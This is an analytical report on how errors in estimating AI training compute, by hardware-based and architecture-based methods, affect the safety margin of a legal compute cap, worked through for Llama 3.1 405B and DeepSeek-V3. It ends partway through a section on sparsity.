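# Measurement error in counting AI training compute, and what it adds to the safety margin of a compute cap

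## What a compute cap counts and where the count can go wrong

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of arithmetic a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. So far, caps exist only in proposals, mainly draft international agreements. The reasoning is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so a cap should keep developers from building models that could do catastrophic harm. The cap is a round number, such as 10^24 operations, but the amount of computation in a training run has to be estimated. Developers, regulators and outside analysts base their estimates on the number of chips, the length of the run or the size of the model, and they can be wrong by a few percent or by a factor of three. A run estimated to be under the cap may therefore exceed it, and whoever sets the cap has to decide how much to lower it to allow for this error.

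The models in question are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Each consists of layers of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction, repeating this for trillions of tokens. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number during training is the model's training compute.

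FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, not the total amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than 50,000 chip-weeks even without pauses.

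### Caps and reporting thresholds

The compute limits now in force are reporting thresholds: crossing one is legal but brings obligations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

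A compute cap makes it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and their verification. They separated strict limits, above which training is prohibited, from regulated limits, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals specify a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

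Counting errors have worse consequences under a cap than under a reporting threshold. A developer who wrongly lands above a reporting threshold does some needless paperwork, and one who wrongly lands below it can file late. Under a cap, an overcount stops a lawful run, while an undercount allows a run that the parties wanted to prevent, and that run produces a finished model. A cap also relies on compute much more heavily than the initial filter that Heim and Koessler defend. They see compute thresholds as an easy way to pick out models for closer study, but consider compute too crude a measure to settle on its own which precautions a model needs.

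### Counting from the hardware

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration of the run in seconds and H the manufacturer's stated peak rate for one chip in FLOP/s. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak rate the run achieved.

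One of the worked examples in the guidelines, Model H, is a language model with 1 billion parameters. Its developer reported 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which gives the product of N and L. In seconds, that is 370,000 × 3,600, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines assume that they ran at half speed, which gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the guidelines print 6.5).

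Chip-hours are recorded, and the chip's data sheet lists its peak rate, though this differs by number format. Utilisation is less certain, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, suggests using 30% when no better estimate is available. For Model H, the range of 20% to 60% would put the count between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

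### Counting from the architecture

The other method ignores the machines and asks how much arithmetic the model needed:

C = 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters that take part in processing each token, and D is the number of tokens. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and the six counts the operations for each parameter and token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. In each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can continue to the layer before. Epoch AI explains that each of these calculations takes about as many operations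 as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four, for a total of six.

The guidelines apply this formula to Model A, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training starts because it doesn't depend on the type of chip, the training time or the utilisation.

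The formula mainly leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same passage. Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts imply that attention adds a share equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent one token inside the model). For a width of 4,096 and passages of 4,096 tokens, that is 8%, which hardly matters. For passages of 131,072 tokens, attention would take 2.7 times as much compute as everything the formula counts. The EU guidelines use the same factor of one-twelfth to test whether attention can be ignored, but apply it to the number of parameters instead of the width, so any model with a billion parameters passes, however long its texts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, puts the usual range of the formula's multiplier at 5 to 8.

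The factor of six is also based on one forward and one backward pass per token. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes practice answers and learns from their scores, requires more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to write each answer, another by a reference model, and then the usual compute for training on it. If the reference model is as large as the model being trained, the total is ten operations per parameter per token, two thirds more than the formula gives.

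Applying both formulas to the same model is a good way to check either one. Model H had 1 billion parameters, so its developer would have needed 110 trillion training tokens for the architecture count to reach 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. No language model with a token count in the guidelines had more than 36 trillion. If Model H also had 36 trillion, the chips must have run at about 16% of their peak rather than 50%. Or perhaps the reported hours included other work, such as running a larger model to help teach the small one. The guidelines don't give enough information to tell which explanation is right. Model H looks like an unusually bad case, since Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods typically agreed, and differed by a factor of two at most, even when some of the inputs were guessed.

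Agreement between the architecture and hardware methods can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Developers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needed, which is the architecture count, by the operations the chips could have done at their peak rate. Putting that figure into the hardware formula simply returns the architecture count. The two methods check each other only if the utilisation figure is estimated independently of the architecture count.

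### Unknown inputs, unsettled definitions and false reports

For Model H, someone lacked an input and assumed a value for it. Outsiders who study a closed model may lack most of the inputs, such as the number of chips, the length of the training run, and the number of parameters and tokens. Developers know these figures for their own models, but they can still miscount if they use profilers, the software tools that count a program's operations. Epoch AI found that profilers can overcount or undercount by a lot, partly because some leave out operations that their makers didn't build them to count.

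A count can also go wrong because nobody has settled what it should include. In 2024 Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method of measurement existed, and proposed counting only pre-training, the long main run on the bulk of the text. The AI Act counts more, including the computation spent on fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and on generating synthetic data (text a model writes for use in training). California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out discarded versions of a model and operations repeated only to save memory.

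For a while these differences had little practical effect, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and at most 14% in the large cases that Heim and Koessler knew of. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of the total when the EU drafted its law, but that newer methods, such as synthetic data and training for step-by-step reasoning, can take significant compute that often goes uncounted. Accounting error is the factor by which the counted compute differs from the true amount under a fixed definition. A gap between two definitions is not a measurement error, because there is no true amount until a rule defines what to count.

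Developers can also lie about their compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who says that 80% of its data centre serves users and 20% does training, when the whole facility is training one model. The true training compute is five times the declared amount. A developer could also declare one large run as several small, unrelated ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check what developers report. Some developers might declare nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100 chips and may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of those chips perform 10^24 FLOP in three days.

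Lowering the cap does not solve deliberate underreporting, because a developer willing to understate its count will do so by however much it takes to stay under the cap. The margin for accounting error should therefore be sized for honest mistakes, leaving false reports to inspections and monitoring.

### Bias and scatter

Some honest mistakes cause bias, which is error in the same direction in every count. For example, some profilers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation because the chip carries out both with a single instruction, but chip makers count two when they state peak rates. A developer who relies on such a profiler will always report half the true compute. Once someone notices the error, they can correct the count by doubling it.

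Suppose an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for every run. The count is a third too high for a run that actually achieved 30%, and a fifth too low for one that achieved 50%. These errors are scatter, so no single correction removes them. Over many runs they roughly cancel if 40% is a fair average, which is good enough for a study of trends. But a cap applies to each run separately, so one serious undercount is enough to let a forbidden run through.

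Rule-makers can bias a compute count on purpose. When chips work in two number formats at once and the two cannot be separated in the logs, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smaller format for everything. Because that rate is the higher of the two, the count may overestimate the compute used, which they accept as the more cautious error.

### From factors to orders of magnitude

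Both formulas are products, so errors in their inputs multiply. If the developer used 10% more chips than an analyst believes, ran them for 20% longer and achieved 1.5 times the utilisation, the true compute is 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.98 times the estimate, even though each error is plausible on its own.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. In base 10, the same three errors are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.18 orders of magnitude, which add up to 0.30. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, an overcount and an undercount by the same factor are also errors of the same size, which is not true of percentages. A count of twice the true amount is 100% too high and a count of half the true amount is 50% too low, but both are wrong by a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude.

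| Error factor | Orders of magnitude | True compute behind a count of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.77 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.1 × 10^24 to 10 × 10^24 |

Errors of known size that all go in the same direction can simply be added, but uncertain errors may partly cancel, so they need to be combined differently.

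### What the safety margin is for

The safety margin is the distance between the cap and the lowest training compute the drafters consider dangerous. If they think danger could begin at 10^26 FLOP and set the cap at 10^24, the margin is two orders of magnitude.

Much of that distance exists because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to make a dangerous model. The strict limits in the treaty proposals reflect this uncertainty, differing by as much as three orders of magnitude. Developers can also improve a model considerably after pre-training, which adds to the uncertainty. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements are worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, or 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

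The margin also has to allow for progress in algorithms, because better training methods achieve the same capability with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that this progress had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, three years of progress would be equivalent to a 16-fold increase in compute, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, so a cap that was safe when signed may not be safe by then.

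Accounting error, the subject of the following cases, adds further to the safety margin. A factor-of-two error adds 0.30 orders of magnitude, about as much as nine months of algorithmic progress. That is small compared with the uncertainty about where danger begins. But disclosure and clear counting rules can reduce accounting error, while they do nothing to slow algorithmic progress.

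## Llama 3.1 405B: two ways of counting one disclosed training run

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its 405-billion-parameter language model, and published nearly everything an outsider needs to count its training compute by both methods. The technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the model's dimensions, compute budget and chip utilisation. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers all three sizes of the model and lists the chip time. No cap applied to the run and Meta had little reason to misstate the figures, so the gap between the two counts shows how much honest counts of the same run can differ.

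### The architecture count and what attention adds

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

This count matches the budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in Meta's paper. The published inputs vary slightly, but too little to matter much to a cap. The model card rounds the data to about 15 trillion tokens, which would lower the count by 4%. Meta's planning curve put the optimum for the same budget at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which give a count of 4.0 × 10^25.

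The larger omission is attention. Erben and colleagues give a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% above the simple one. (They put the gap at 6%, presumably as a share of the larger figure.) In each attention layer, the model turns every token into several lists of numbers, compares each token's list with those of the other tokens in the passage, and blends information from them according to how well they match. The formula counts operations per parameter, so it covers preparing the lists but misses the comparing and blending, which multiply one token's numbers by another's without using any parameters.

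*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a fuller formula that, for each token, adds 12 × layers × width × passage length to the six operations per parameter. The 12 is derived in the same way as the six. Comparing tokens takes a multiplication and an addition, blending them takes another of each, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations, which adds eight more.

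Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Its parameters account for 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token. At 8,192 tokens per passage, the length Meta used for most of the training, attention adds 2.0 × 10^11, or 8%. At 131,072 tokens, it adds 3.2 × 10^12, more than the parameters account for. Because long passages take so much extra compute, Meta left them to the final stages of pre-training, which used about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total.

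If that whole 5% had run at the full length, the fuller formula would put the run at 4.35 × 10^25 FLOP, 15% above the simple count and well above Erben and colleagues' figure. The formula gives a higher figure because it counts every possible comparison between tokens, including the half that are unnecessary because a language model compares each token only with those before it. Leaving those out gives 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to Erben and colleagues' figure to suggest that they left them out too. Even this is probably a little high, because Meta lengthened the passages in six steps and stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents in the same passage. The second measure can save a lot of computation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent run with the same kind of restriction, puts attention at only about 2% of pre-training operations.

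NVIDIA's published, itemised count for Llama 3.1 405B, which includes every comparison, is 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per passage of 8,192 tokens. That is 9% above the simple formula, but about one percentage point of the difference comes from an error. The calculation uses 16 for a dimension of the attention layers that Meta's paper lists as 8. Every version of the architecture count for this run is within 15% of the simplest one.

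### The hardware count

The model card lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At their peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s), the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips with the longest passages. These rates give a count between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A utilisation of 40% gives 4.4 × 10^25, which is 16% above the simple architecture count and 8% above the detailed one.

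Downtime probably explains most of the gap. The utilisation figures describe the chips' speed while training was running, whereas the hours in the model card cover all the chip time the training required. In one 54-day period Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and it reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the chips trained for exactly 90% of the hours at 41% utilisation, their average over all the hours was 37% and the count falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost the same as the detailed architecture count. The match is partly luck, since 90% is only a lower bound and the hours may include some fine-tuning. But the error is a bias, because multiplying a speed measured during smooth running by the total hours always overcounts.

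The near-agreement is also weak evidence that Meta counted its operations correctly, because a utilisation figure based on the architecture count carries any mistake in that count into the hardware count. The comparison does test the record of chips and hours, which seems to be sound.

An outsider who knew the chip hours but not the utilisation would get a much less precise count. The usual utilisation range of 20% to 60% gives a count between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a threefold spread. The best single guess is the geometric mean of the two ends, 34.6%, which limits the error to a factor of 1.73 (0.24 orders of magnitude) in either direction. For Llama it happens to give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, uses a narrower range of 30% to 50% for large runs, which gives 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI still prefers to count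 operations from the architecture whenever it has the details, because a hardware count usually depends on an assumed utilisation.

### Why chips run below their peak

Chips wait for data from memory and often for earlier calculations to finish, and spreading a model over thousands of chips adds more waiting. Meta divided the layers of Llama among 16 groups of chips, which worked like stations on an assembly line. At the start of each training step, the later groups were idle until the first results reached them, and at the end, the groups that finished first were idle until the others were done. Dividing the batch of training text into more portions reduces the share of time spent waiting. When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 but kept the total batch the same, each assembly line had half as much text to process, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

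Other losses are harder to plan for. One slow chip can hold up thousands of others, and the effect of higher midday temperatures on the chips made Meta's throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling machine learning systems, estimates 39.1% utilisation for the Llama run, which is inside the reported range, but it calculates only the losses from communication between chips and from idle time on the assembly lines. Together these make a factor of 0.93. Everything else, including slow chips and pauses to save progress, goes into a factor of 0.42 that the tool's analytical model does not derive. So far, anyone who wants a reliable utilisation figure has to measure it.

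Knowing the model and the chip isn't enough either. NVIDIA measured 54% to 56% utilization for Llama 3.1 405B on 576 to 2,304 H100s, in the same 16-bit number format that Meta reports. These tests ran for 50 steps on synthetic data, and NVIDIA timed only the last step, which excluded failures and restarts. NVIDIA also counts operations generously, which raises the percentage by a few points. Yet an outsider who reasonably took 55% from this benchmark would put Meta's run at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.6 times the architecture count.

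Published utilisation figures for recent runs are scarce. In an analysis of how training compute has grown, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and these rose slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 per year. The *Beam Model Technical Report* goes against that trend. On newer B300 chips, pre-training reached 21% in steady running but only 18% averaged over all executed steps, because the system needed time to warm up after each restart. A later phase with passages of about 32,000 tokens reached 13.7%. The last two figures are below the range that outsiders normally assume.

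The table applies several of these rates to Meta's 30.84 million chip hours.

| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Count (FLOP) | Relative to 3.79 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | *Beam Model Technical Report*, all executed steps | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0.52 |
| 20% | Low end of the usual range | 2.2 × 10^25 | 0.58 |
| 38% | Meta, longest passages | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.10 |
| 43% | Meta, 8,192 chips | 4.7 × 10^25 | 1.25 |
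| 55% | NVIDIA, benchmark of the same model | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.59 |
| 60% | High end of the usual range | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.74 |

For a cap, the high end of the utilization range matters more than the low end. An analyst who assumes 40% utilization for a run that achieved 18% overcounts its compute by a factor of 2.2, which may stop a lawful run. Assuming 30% for a developer who achieves 55% undercounts by a factor of 1.8, which may let a forbidden run through. The margin has to cover the second mistake, so drafters need to know how efficient the best developers are, rather than how efficient developers are on average.

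### Operations needed and operations executed

The percentages so far count only the operations the model needs, but chips often execute more. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass uses. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Full recomputation repeats the entire forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter and token to the original six. This raises the count from 6PD to about 8PD, a third more (0.12 orders of magnitude). The extra operations add nothing to the model's training because they only reproduce the discarded activations.

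*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) calls the two quantities model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs. It also describes selective recomputation, which uses less compute than full recomputation because it repeats only the comparing and blending in the attention layers. By the paper's own operation counts, this adds a share equal to the passage length divided by 18 times the model's width, or 2.8% for a model of Llama's width with passages of 8,192 tokens. The approximation printed in the paper has 6 in place of 18, which would make it 8%. With either figure, an outsider who knows only that a developer used recomputation can't tell whether to add that smaller share or the 33% for full recomputation.

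Each run therefore has two utilisation figures, and confusing them creates an error even when both are correct. *MLSYSIM* cites an older run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, with a hardware utilisation of 57.8% and a model utilisation of 46.2%. Using hardware utilisation in the hardware formula gives a count 25% higher than using model utilisation. A regulator who read the operation counters on the chips would also get the higher count.

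Meta saved enough memory to train on passages of 8,192 tokens without recomputation, so for about 95% of the tokens, the number of operations executed should nearly equal the number needed. An outsider who assumed full recomputation and used 8PD would get 5.1 × 10^25 operations, which is a third too high. This error disappears if the law states which of the two quantities it limits, as the EU's guidelines do.

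### How well the two methods agree across models

One run cannot show how large the gap usually is. Erben and colleagues include a comparison by Epoch AI of 23 pairs of estimates, for models whose developers disclosed enough to count both ways. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 (± 0.68), or 0.15 orders of magnitude, and the regression had an R² of 0.897. Erben and colleagues also rely on the earlier finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. But if the ± 0.68 is a standard deviation, which the chart's caption doesn't specify, a pair that differs by a factor of 2.1 would not be unusual. It seems safer to treat a factor of two as a common upper value than as a limit.

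Even with a high R², estimates for individual models can be far off, because R² compares the scatter with the spread of the whole sample, and AI models differ in training compute by many orders of magnitude. If the regression used logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, an R² of 0.897 would leave a typical scatter of 0.48 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of three.

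A sample of 23 is also too small to show much about rare, large errors, which are the ones that would let a run exceed a cap undetected. Even if all 23 pairs had agreed to within a factor of two, as many as 12% of all runs could still differ by more than that (at 95% confidence), and that calculation assumes a random sample. This sample contains only models whose developers published their chip hours, model size and data. A developer that keeps such details secret may have unusual methods or unusually efficient chips, and nobody outside can check. Two estimates can also agree and both be too low, as happens if a developer leaves a training phase out of both its token count and its chip hours.

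Erben and colleagues make two practical recommendations based on their comparison, and neither suits a cap very well. They advise developers to report the harmonic mean of the two estimates. For Llama's 3.79 × 10^25 and 4.39 × 10^25, this gives a sensible 4.07 × 10^25, but the harmonic mean is always closer to the lower figure. For estimates of 1 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24, it is 1.5 × 10^24, while the geometric mean is 1.7 × 10^24. They also suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. If honest counts rarely differ by much more than a factor of two, a developer could understate one of them by a factor of four or five without crossing that threshold. A regulator enforcing a cap would want an explanation for a much smaller gap.

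### A ceiling without a utilisation figure

A regulator can avoid the utilisation problem by setting U to 1, as if the chips had run at their peak rate throughout. For Llama this gives 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP, 2.9 times the architecture count (0.46 orders of magnitude). No chip can exceed its peak rate, so the result is never too low, provided the chip hours are complete and the peak rate is the one for the number format the developer used.

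The ceiling overcounts by a large factor that depends on the developer's utilisation. At the 55% utilisation in NVIDIA's benchmark, the ceiling is 1.8 times the operations the model needs, and at the 18% in the Beam report it is 5.6 times. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP enforced this way, the more efficient developer could use 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model and the other only 1.8 × 10^23. The ceiling for Llama would exceed California's reporting threshold of 10^26, although both ordinary counts put the run at less than half of that. However, drafters who enforce a cap through the ceiling don't need to add a margin for utilisation error, because the ceiling already covers the worst case.

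Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could calculate such a figure without seeing a customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls this compute accounting. A provider's billing records, which customers can hardly falsify, show how many chips of which type a customer had and for how long. The paper multiplies the chips' peak rate by the time and an assumed utilisation to get a "theoretical compute budget", which it describes as an upper limit for any single training run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

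That holds only if the assumed utilisation is high enough. In one example, Heim and colleagues assume 34%, almost exactly what Meta's chip hours and the simple architecture count imply for Llama. But if a customer achieved 55% and used all the chips for one run, the provider's upper limit would be too low by a factor of 1.6. In the same example, they estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. At 989 TFLOP/s and 34% utilisation, those chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26, so they either allowed some slack or assumed a lower peak rate.

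Providers can also measure what the chips do, using performance counters, memory traffic or power consumption. Heim and colleagues call the result the empirical compute budget. It is more precise but still an upper bound, because the provider cannot tell whether every operation contributed to the training run. Reading the counters may require the chip maker's software, and power consumption is an indirect guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

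The ceiling is also looser when the provider knows less about the run. Meta trained Llama on at most 16,384 of the roughly 24,000 chips in a cluster. A provider that knew only that one customer had rented the whole cluster for the same period would calculate a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the architecture count. If a developer splits a run between providers, each provider's ceiling covers only its own share. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer who splits a run may stay under the limit at every provider, but the number of chips it rents at one time can still reveal the scale of the run.

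## DeepSeek-V3: counting a model that uses only part of itself

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Many newer models are sparse, so each token passes through only a small part of the model. The architecture formula still works for sparse models if P is the number of active parameters, those used by a single token, but the publicized figure is usually the total. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. An analyst who puts the total into the formula gets a compute count 18 times too high.

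### How tokens reach their experts

Each layer of a language model combines attention with a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small component called the router scores every expert for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token, and the layer multiplies each one's output by a weight from the router and adds up the results.

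According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers, and all but the first three use experts. Each of these 58 layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, from which the router picks eight for each token. The choice varies by token, so all the experts get trained, but the average routed expert processes only 1 in 32 of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 460 billion. Putting total parameters into the formula means assuming that every expert processed every token.

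The active share of the whole model is higher than 1 in 32, because some parts work on every token. Tao and colleagues write this as

P_total = P_always + N × P_expert

P_active = P_always + K × P_expert

where N is the number of routed experts and K the number the router picks. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks DeepSeek-V3 down layer by layer. Its figures imply that the parts in constant use, such as attention and the shared experts, have 17.1 billion parameters, and that one routed expert in each of the 58 layers adds up to 2.554 billion. The total is then 17.1 + 256 × 2.554 = 671 billion, and the active part is 17.1 + 8 × 2.554 = 37.5 billion, which DeepSeek gives as 37.

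The router sends every token to exactly eight experts, so the compute count doesn't depend on which ones it picks. Some training systems limit how many tokens each expert processes and drop the excess, which makes the formula overcount slightly. DeepSeek balanced the load across experts well enough that it dropped no tokens.

### What the active parameters give, and what they miss

With active parameters, the count for pre-training is

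C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

Using total parameters gives an estimate of 5.96 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 1.26 orders of magnitude above the estimate from active parameters. This gap is far larger than any of the errors in counting Llama. It is also easy to avoid, because the chips only did arithmetic with the active parameters, and Erben and colleagues tell developers to use that count.

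The lower figure is more than three times a proposed cap of 10^24, but less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3's base model beat Llama's on most benchmarks. Drafters who worked out a dangerous level of compute from dense models would therefore set it too high for sparse ones. The part of the margin that covers better algorithms should account for this difference. Counting total parameters would be a poor way to correct for it.

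The simple count leaves out some of the work. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token for passages of 4,096 tokens. The active parameters account for 222 billion. Most of the remaining operations are attention, and including them all raises the count by 13%, to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper also reports a chip speed that counts every comparison between tokens, including the unnecessary half. That speed implies 280 billion operations per token and a count of 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 26% above the simple count.

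For Llama, the fuller formula added only 8%, even with every comparison between tokens included and passages twice as long as DeepSeek's. Attention makes up a larger share of DeepSeek-V3's compute because the experts reduce computation only in the feed-forward networks. This shrinks the part of the count that the simpler formula covers but doesn't reduce the comparisons between tokens.

DeepSeek also trained a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead and that users of the finished model can discard. The 37 billion active parameters don't include it. Judging from its published dimensions, it probably added about 4% to the training operations. Recomputation added perhaps another 3%, but only to a count of operations executed.

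### Checking the count against the chip hours

DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The H800 has the same peak rate as the H100 in a 16-bit number format, 989 TFLOP/s, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The count of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is 35% of this, which is a typical utilisation.

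But DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, an eight-bit format with twice the peak rate. Utilisation was only 17% of the FP8 peak. An outsider who knows that DeepSeek used FP8 and assumes 40% utilisation, about right for Llama, would estimate 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.3 times the actual figure.

Both percentages are correct, and the mistake is multiplying a utilisation typical of one format by the peak rate of another. Even DeepSeek's own figures can lead to this mistake. Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 39% or 44% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how they count attention. Mistakenly multiplying the FP8 peak by 44% gives 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

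Faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the whole run in proportion, because attention and a few other operations stayed in higher precision and sending tokens to experts on other machines takes time. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Tao and colleagues found in their early tests that adding experts slowed training even when the useful work per token barely changed. Assuming a utilisation typical of dense models therefore tends to overcount the compute of a mixture-of-experts run, even with the right peak rate.

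For a cap, undercounting matters more than overcounting. If a developer reached 40% of the FP8 peak but the regulator assumed 40% of the 16-bit peak, the count would be half the true amount. Erben and colleagues recommend using the higher peak rate for everything when a run mixes formats, which protects against this undercount but can produce overcounts like the 7.6 × 10^24 above.

The chip hours rule out the compute count based on total parameters. To perform the 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP that this count implies, the chips would have had to run at more than three times their FP8 peak. A regulator with only a rough record of chip time could reject that figure.

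The published chip hours are weaker evidence for the finer details, because they may not come from a log. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published total of 2,664,000. Zhao and colleagues give a speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, the whole run takes 54 days and 2.67 million chip hours, so the published total leaves no time for failures or restarts. Someone probably multiplied the normal hours per trillion tokens by the number of tokens, although the run may have been exceptionally smooth (DeepSeek does call it remarkably stable). If the hours were calculated this way, they are not independent of the token count, and a cloud provider's bill for the same run would show more hours.

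Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* allows a better check because it lists downtime separately. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its architecture count is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3's. The 6,144 chips ran for 21.9 days and spent 77% of that time on steps that contributed to the final model. At the average utilisation of 18%, this gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, only 8% above the architecture count. Counting all 21.9 days would give 4.7 × 10^24.

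### Which zeros count

A mixture-of-experts model skips whole networks at a time. Developers can also set individual parameters to zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a chip that can locate the zeros can save time by skipping them. Nvidia's chips can do this for a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. At best, this halves the time the multiplication takes.

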